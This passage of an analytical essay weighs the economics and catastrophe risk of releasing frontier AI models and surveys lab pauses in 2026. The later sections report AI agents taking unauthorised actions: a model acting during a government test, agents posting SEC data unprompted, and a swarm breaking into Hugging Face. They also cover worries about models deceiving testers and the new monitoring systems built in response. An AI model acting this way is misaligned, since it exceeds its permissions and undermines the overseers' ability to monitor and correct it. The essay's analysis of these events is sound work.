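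In this simple model, a lab that keeps safety's share of its budget at 20% gets the same percentage change in risk as one that keeps it at 5%. In the unfavourable case, the lab could still prevent risk from rising by increasing safety's share as the budget grew. It would need to spend about $6.4 billion of the $50 billion on safety research, or nearly 13%.

Nobody knows the true exponents, and they may change as spending grows. If some experiments are possible only on a frontier model, the first few billion dollars could help safety research a great deal. After that, each extra dollar may help less, as Gan assumes for computing power. A lab could also run out of good safety researchers before it runs out of money. The case for raising capital is therefore stronger for a lab that can't yet study frontier models than for one that already has $131 billion.

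### Money that rivals would have spent anyway

Defenders reply that the $38 billion is the wrong number to look at, because investors would otherwise have given the money to a less careful rival. That changes the result a lot if it is true. Suppose the careful lab spends 5% of the new $40 billion on safety research, and its rivals would have spent 1%. The net effect on the whole industry depends on how much of the $40 billion would have gone to those rivals:

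| Money rivals would have received | Extra safety spending | Extra other spending |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | $2.0 billion | $38.0 billion |
| Half | $1.8 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 90% | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All of it | $1.6 billion | −$1.6 billion |

If all the money would otherwise have gone to rivals, raising it is clearly good for safety. If only half would have, raising it still adds about $10 of industry spending on other things for every extra dollar on safety.

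The true proportion is unknown but unlikely to be close to 100%. Investors can move money into AI from other industries, and a lab that persuades them that AI is profitable may also help its competitors raise more. Rivals may also increase their own spending to keep up. OpenAI cited how much other companies were investing as a reason to raise more. If rivals with combined budgets of $200 billion spent 10% more in response, that would add $20 billion, nearly all of it for purposes other than safety.

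Every company can also give this reply. OpenAI can say that Anthropic would have spent the money, Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI, and both can point to China. Each may be right that a rival would have spent its next dollar, even as the race as a whole gets faster. A rule that slowed all of them at once would avoid this problem, and Amodei now calls for one.

### What investors reward

Investors can affect safety without asking for a dangerous release, because managers may anticipate what will please them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic presented new models in early September, when Anthropic was closer than OpenAI to listing its shares. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might stop some legitimate tasks. Anthropic advertised that its safeguards would now interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less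 often, and cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often for some users.

The timing is consistent with the worry about investors, but it is weak evidence for it. The earlier biology filter had blocked much harmless research, and a more accurate filter could let honest users through while still stopping attackers. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the new filters miss to tell whether they are better or just looser.

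Events on 30 November seem to suggest the opposite. Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, and its ordinary shares, which had traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, rose. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a rise of about 7% at the opening, and *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (Europa Press, 2026) reported a rise of 12% later in the day. The shares closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, above the offer price of $83, and the company's value grew by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion.

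Part of the rise probably had other causes. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports the view that safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below the offer price the week before. Other AI stocks also rose that day, with Alphabet gaining 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and investors may have taken this as a sign of how capable its models were.

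The episode shows that investors will not always punish a delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose, but here that purpose did no visible harm. However, a six-week delay in training does not affect current sales, so it is weak evidence of how shareholders would react if Anthropic withdrew a popular model for a year while OpenAI kept selling one.

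Selling shares to the public also has a safety advantage, because a listed company has to disclose more. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Eight days later, it said it had done so. The filings also gave outsiders figures for revenue, costs and computing commitments. Aprill says it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it does not have to publish much.

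### Paying without a product, or without investors

A lab can raise capital without releasing its AI to the public by asking investors to wait. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned for its first product to be a safe superintelligence. By spring 2025, the company had raised about $3 billion without a product to sell, and its researchers didn't have to serve customers or launch a new model each quarter.

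But $3 billion would cover Anthropic's costs for only about two weeks. Safe Superintelligence needs less because it does not serve millions of users, but it will struggle to match the frontier if that takes tens of billions of dollars a year. Its investors also expect a return eventually. A company that earns nothing until it builds a superintelligence has a strong reason to declare the superintelligence safe when it is finished, and the public has no earlier versions to learn from. The plan removes the pressure for frequent releases but creates a very large gap between internal and public models.

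Governments could pay without expecting a profit, and they have financed very large projects before. The Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money, about a third of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend. A public lab could hold back a model without disappointing shareholders. But it might face other pressures, because governments want military advantages and do not like to fall behind other countries. It would also give the state direct control of the strongest AI, one of the outcomes Altman wants to prevent through wide access.

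Several countries could pool their money, as European governments do at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Members of a joint project would have less reason to race one another and could agree on when to stop. But CERN costs well under $2 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in one quarter. A joint project at the frontier of AI would need a budget many times larger, and its members would have to trust each other with technology that many of them regard as a source of military power. It would also have to attract the leading researchers or bring in the existing labs, or it would be one more competitor.

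A cheaper option is to fund safety research separately from the models. The claim that donations can't cover the cost applies to frontier computing as a whole, but the safety budget in the example is only $2.5 billion, which governments and even large foundations could afford. Some of the money could also come from the labs themselves. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the closing price on 30 November, that stock would be worth about $71 billion, and spending 3.5% of it each year would cover the whole safety budget.

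The fund does not have to support safety research, and its value would fall if bad news from that research drove down Anthropic's shares. Selling the shares early and spreading the money over other investments would remove most of this conflict of interest. Independent researchers would still need access to frontier models and enough computing power to run experiments on them, and the labs control both. A lab that argues it must raise capital for the sake of safety could provide that access without waiting for the next round of funding.

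## Weighing the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

The first two premises offer reasons to release a model soon, and the next two hold that the danger is small enough to allow it. Judging them together requires comparing a likely, moderate benefit with an unlikely but enormous loss. Several economists and a philosopher have tried to do this with formal models. Some of their calculations justify accepting almost no risk of human extinction, and one justifies accepting a risk of 97%. The results differ mostly because the researchers count different benefits and include different people's lives, and much less because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

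### The break-even calculation

In the simplest comparison, waiting is worth it if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit forgone

Suppose a six-month delay forgoes benefits worth 0.5% of a year's output, and a catastrophe would cost 50 years' output. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 ÷ 50 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. A delay that lowered the probability from 1% to 0.98% would be worth twice what it cost.

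A loss of 0.5% of a year's output is a high estimate, which favors release. In the United States it would be about $145 billion, roughly ten times the earlier rough estimate of what chatbot users would lose by waiting six months for a better model. But the loss could be far higher if the delay also held back an important cure. If it were 5% of a year's output, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points to be justified.

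Such small numbers favour waiting only if waiting lowers the risk. Suppose that withholding a model lowers the chance of a catastrophe from misuse by 0.03 percentage points, but the lab meanwhile uses the model to build a successor that outsiders know nothing about, which adds 0.04 points to the risk of catastrophe. The delay then raises the total risk by 0.01 points, and society also loses the benefits of release. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against this delay. People can therefore agree that the stakes are enormous and still disagree about whether to wait.

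### The risk that faster growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), the economist Jones considers AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when first used. He calculates the highest one-time risk a society should accept in exchange for the faster growth.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). Each time a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction in four cases. In two, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and in two it also halves the death rate.

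| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth would be worth a risk of only 7.1% because, when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Jones starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, this puts life today at 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Infinite wealth could add only one point, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that anyway, once later years are discounted. AI therefore adds half a point out of seven, which is 7.1%.

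This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cared only about the expected length of their life would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death for this. Jones gives less weight to later years, which reduces the figure to 25% for the longer life alone. The rest of the 26.5% to 30.4% in the table comes from wealth.

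If γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances. This weakens the argument for public release, because cures are among the least certain benefits of AI and can often reach patients without the AI being released to the public.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* takes the risk as given, whereas Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and that spending can make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

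How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

A rule of thumb shows where such numbers come from. With these assumptions about effectiveness, the share of GDP to spend is roughly

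60 × the risk of extinction − 20%

The first part of the rule is the value of the lives that safety work could save. The second part, which is subtracted from it, reflects how hard it is to reduce the risk. If the risk is 0.5%, the rule gives 30% − 20% = 10%, close to the 8.3% in the full model. If the risk is 0.2%, the first part is only 12%, less than the 20% subtracted, so the best amount to spend is nothing.

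Jones tried many combinations of assumptions, and the best amount to spend averaged more than 8% of GDP a year. In most cases it was at least 1%, or about $290 billion a year in the United States, even though he gave no weight to future generations.

Delaying a release is another way to improve safety. The one-off cost of 0.5% of a year's output seems small compared with these sums, but spending the same amount on better safeguards might reduce the risk more.

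### Four steps to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into steps. The "p(doom)" of the title is a common name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They define four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- p₁ is the probability that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people.
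- p₂ is the probability that this AI takes over society's most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them.

Together they give

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The total is almost the same if such AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, and then has a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of going wrong later. But the chance that people have very capable AI and stay in control of it is 70% in the second case, compared with 25% in the first. Two people who give the same p(doom) may therefore expect very different benefits from AI and want different precautions.

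Published guesses of p(doom) range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI). Growiec and Prettner note that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%.

They also calculate how much risk a planner acting for everyone should accept. If AI raised growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, the limit would be 45% with γ at 1 but only 0.28% with γ at 1.5, the value they consider more realistic.

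The 0.28% limit is probably too strict. The model's results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption when γ is 1.5, whereas Jones uses six times. With Jones's value, the model gives a limit of about 16%, which is still within the range of risks that the heads of AI companies have mentioned.

### People who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

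Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would increase life expectancy if

(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose a launch has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes in that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The benefit and the harm almost cancel out, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a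 best delay of about eight months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, and zero if it is 5%.

In the two cases with a delay, the launch happens once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Few people would call that safe, but in this model waiting any longer would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. He advises developers to build the system quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system takes five years to build, and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year while it is being built. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is about nine months.

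The case for delaying a release without delaying training depends on what the lab does during the pause. If the lab uses the finished system to build a stronger one, it may create a new danger before it has dealt with the old one. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or into military programmes, and he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

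### People not yet born

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they are counted and humanity could survive for another million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. In the example with a 20% risk, the delay had to lower the risk by two percentage points, or 20,000 times as much. Bostrom argued in 2003 that counting future generations could justify even very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

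Giving more weight to the future does not always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth without lengthening lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. This result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could develop the same AI more safely ten years later, nearly all future generations would still live longer.

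Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he acknowledges, many people think that extinction is worse, and adopting that view would lower the acceptable risk.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a calculation that leaves out so many moral questions has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he does not claim only the interests of existing people matter, and that he sees his analysis as one part of a more complicated moral view. That is a reasonable defence, but it means his 97% figure can't be used as a limit on acceptable risk.

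### From building AI to releasing a model

All these models are about whether or when to develop and use very powerful AI. Releasing a single AI system involves only part of the benefit and part of the risk.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 2% of a year's output over six months, three-quarters of which would come from internal use and a limited release. Delaying public release by six months would then cost 0.5% of a year's output, as in the break-even example. Suppose also that the model carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, with 0.15 percentage points from internal use and 0.05 from public release. If the delay eliminated the risk from public release, its benefit would be five times its cost. But if attackers could get nearly the same help from a rival's model, public release might add only 0.005 percentage points of risk, and the delay would cost twice as much as it saved.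 In both cases, the larger risk from internal use would remain.

The limits in Jones's table are also far too high for a single release, because they represent the total risk worth accepting for a permanent rise in growth. Suppose that growth required 50 successive releases, each with a 0.1% risk of extinction. The total risk would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, which would use up the entire limit for γ = 2. A developer that judged each release separately might find all 50 acceptable without considering the total risk.

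### Guessed probabilities

Critics can point out that the probabilities in this kind of calculation are guesses, and that small changes in them can reverse the result. In another of Jones's examples, AI brings 10% growth for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a risk of extinction. If γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1%, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the best choice is never to use it. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", and expert guesses about the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

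One reply is that anyone who decides to release or withhold a model is already guessing at the risk, and writing the guess down lets others challenge it. Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of guesses. Even if p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each and γ is 1, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger. The break-even calculation needs even less information, because it depends on how much a delay changes the risk, not on the total risk. But nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points, and people disagree about whether delaying a release raises or lowers the risk.

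Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He therefore objects to treating the risk as fixed, as if building AI were like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

This is a good answer to anyone who treats p(doom) as fixed, but it also makes a release harder to justify. Suppose a model carries a 4% risk, just below Jones's limit of 4.9%, and a year of work would cut it to 1%. The lab could defend going ahead if the risk were fixed. Since the lab can reduce it, it also has to explain why the benefits of releasing the model now are worth an extra three percentage points of risk. Amodei's view that the risks can become very small is also a forecast, and a careful lab cannot control what its rivals do.

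### The value of waiting

Even a release with a positive expected value can be a mistake if waiting would be better. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, and releasing it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe but does irreversible damage of 5,000 if it is faulty. Releasing it now has an expected value of 99 − 50 = 49. Now suppose that six months of testing would reduce the expected value by 5 but would find the fault four times out of five. The expected value of testing first is 99 − 5 − 10 = 84. If the developer could undo the damage by withdrawing the model, there would be much less reason to wait.

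Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, but his main calculations leave this out. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to find the best length of pause, but later discovered a coding error. In the corrected results, some pauses were worthwhile after all.

Defenders of early release can reply that waiting helps only if people use the time to learn something or to make the model safer. If the tests in the example found nothing, waiting would lower the expected value from 49 to 44. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die before a cure arrives.

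Bostrom includes both the deaths and the learning in a version of his model with safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 80%, the system would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with about half the time at 20% and about 73% of the time at 10%. Tests like these are good at catching extremely dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% one.

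In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify an earlier launch. The value of waiting is therefore a reason to base the launch date on evidence, and that date may be sooner than a cautious developer had planned. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

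### Risk without consent

Adding up benefits and harms also leaves out that most people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on this point because a heart patient can refuse an operation, while a catastrophe would also kill people who had wanted to wait.

There may be no level of risk that everyone would accept. Suppose success would let each person live another 100 years. Someone aged 75 who expects to live another 10 years would gain, on average, if the risk was below 90%. Someone aged 20 who expects another 60 years would gain only if it was below 40%. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to favour an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise finds that poorer people would accept more risk in exchange for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

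The people who make the decision may not be typical either. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think their careers suggest they are unusually tolerant of risk. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs in general are "not very risk averse". In his model, someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 would accept a risk about seven times as high as someone with a γ of 2, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on whose preferences are used.

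Defenders of release can answer that delay also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to it. A patient with an incurable disease has not consented to wait for a safer model. If every person had a veto over any risk to their life, nobody could build a power station or run an airline. Societies usually settle such conflicts through elections, laws and compensation for victims, without asking each person.

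This is a good answer to the claim that nobody may ever impose a risk on others, but it does not give a company the right to choose the level of risk for everyone. Power stations and airlines operate under rules that someone else made and can enforce. A legal limit on the risk from new AI models would give people some say through their governments, although foreigners and future generations would still have no vote.

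## Cautious views inside the labs and what they have changed

Until governments set such a limit, the people at the labs have more influence over the risk than anyone else. Many of them want to slow down, but they disagree about what to slow. Some would hold back only the public release of a new model. Others would also restrict internal use, delay the training of the next model, or stop developing stronger models.

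### What people would slow, and why

| What they would slow | Who takes this view | What they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Safeguards make the marginal risk tolerable (premise 3) |
| Internal use for AI research | Dario Amodei | Safety research keeps pace (premise 4) |
| Training of the next model, for a time | Amodei and, after accidents, Sam Altman | Safety research keeps pace (premise 4) |
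| All training of stronger models | Other staff at both companies | Safety research keeps pace, or soon will (premise 4) |

Slowing only public release is hard to defend. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that can trick its testers is also dangerous to use inside the company, so the danger is as much a reason not to train it as not to sell it. Keeping models internal makes more sense if the main worry is misuse, because strangers with bad intentions never get access. In one version Mills describes, companies keep their strongest models to themselves and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics.

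Some employees also doubt premise 5. They told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

### Disputes before 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 over how, not whether, to build frontier models. Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, told Fortune in 2023 that his group believed models would keep improving with more computing power and that developers would need to work on alignment as well as scale. He later said on Lex Fridman's podcast that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own. The split gave cautious researchers another place to work, but it also created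 a strong rival to OpenAI.

OpenAI's board used its formal power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. The announcement did not mention safety. But Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to block the release. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Their pressure helped to restore Altman as chief executive, which shows that staff pressure does not always favour caution.

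Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. His complaints about OpenAI's priorities and the computing power his team received are relevant to premises 4 and 5, but he did not argue that the company should stop releasing models.

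Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, has moved closer to OpenAI's view of release. When he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he planned to release nothing before a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, partly because people struggle to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He said that even if his company went straight for superintelligence, it would release the result gradually. He therefore came to accept much of premise 2 while remaining very worried about superintelligence.

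Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and perhaps cured cancer. His view challenges premise 1, because a lab can publish such results without giving the public a chatbot. But Google also sells public access to its Gemini models, so a lab leader who prefers slower release may still follow competitors in releasing quickly.

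### The July letter and the summer pauses

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still had different emphases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. OpenAI had also become more cautious about automating its own work. According to The Decoder, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stopped referring to fully automated research and predicted that AI might do "a significant fraction" of it by March 2028. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

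The two positions came together on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories from AI companies. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Pachocki among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

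The 2026 letter was an unusual act of dissent, signed by a chief executive alongside his staff. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, several of them anonymous, signed a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. The newer letter was easier for managers to accept because it asked for the ability to slow everyone down and did not commit any company to slowing down first.

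Agreement about pace did not extend to open weights. The AI Daily Brief reported that days before the letter, nearly every major technology company had urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined that appeal after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI paused training because models had attacked real systems during safety tests and because it thought its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack in its Preparedness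 Framework.

The pause did not stop releases. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its product launches alone would not have revealed the pause, and news of the pause could have misled people into thinking that no stronger model was coming.

OpenAI used the time partly to build better monitoring. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and Nolan reports that it pauses the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. 刘 reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. Meanwhile, investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its quarterly revenue had risen by 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

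Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it too had paused training of unreleased models, in its case for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including the one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

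OpenAI paused again on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. It set no date for resuming and would itself judge whether it had met that condition.

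Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. It may have made pausing more acceptable, but both companies attributed the pauses mainly to accidents. Pausing after an accident does not protect people if the first accident is too severe to survive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

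### A resignation and Amodei's September essay

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and that he criticised unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do.

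Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the public agreement of important staff who remained at Anthropic as new. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. His agreement is harder to dismiss than a departing employee's warning, which may reflect private grievances. It is also direct evidence against premise 4 from someone whose job is to make that premise true.

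Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to AI risk had surged after Coxon's post. The resignation may not have prompted the essay, since Anthropic had already said it would soon explain how it meant to support coordinated pacing.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents had cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

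He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models are much more informative. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment research.

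In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the United States would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei no longer assumed that safety research could keep up without slower progress in capabilities, but he did not ask labs to stop training models.

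### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, listed several delays that the company had made or planned. They apply to different decisions:

| What Anthropic held back | Decision affected | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models for the public | Release | Until its misuse filters improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Internal use | No length given |
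| Pretraining of the next model | Training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each frontier-advancing model in research on stronger ones | Internal use | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The six weeks apply to training, and the pause in releases has no end date, although some headlines reported a six-week delay to a release. Anthropic limited use of the model it held back internally while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

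Anthropic delayed the training to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer pauses. He also said that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from teams that build stronger models. Customers kept their access to the existing models.

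The two limits on internal use are short or apply to a single model, but they matter because pausing release alone would have let Anthropic keep using its best model to build the next one. Lotz reports that Amodei sees the 14-day wait as a first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law he proposes would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it.

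### OpenAI's proposed limits

In an OpenAI post published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up that control.

They proposed that the limit on AI's ability relative to people could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. This approach limits how far AI may advance but, unlike Amodei's six weeks, doesn't set how long the advance must take.

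Constantin reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The standard definition is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If it gives each a probability of 1 in 5, its perplexity is 5. A lower score means a better model.

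Perplexity is useful because every lab can calculate it on the same text. But it mainly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models grew more dangerous. Perplexity is also hard to use for comparing models with people. In a 2022 experiment, Redwood Research found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans.

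The post must therefore rely on its other test, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. Interpreted strictly, the test implies that the first threshold should be close to the abilities of today's models, but Altman and Brockman do not say whether they accept this.

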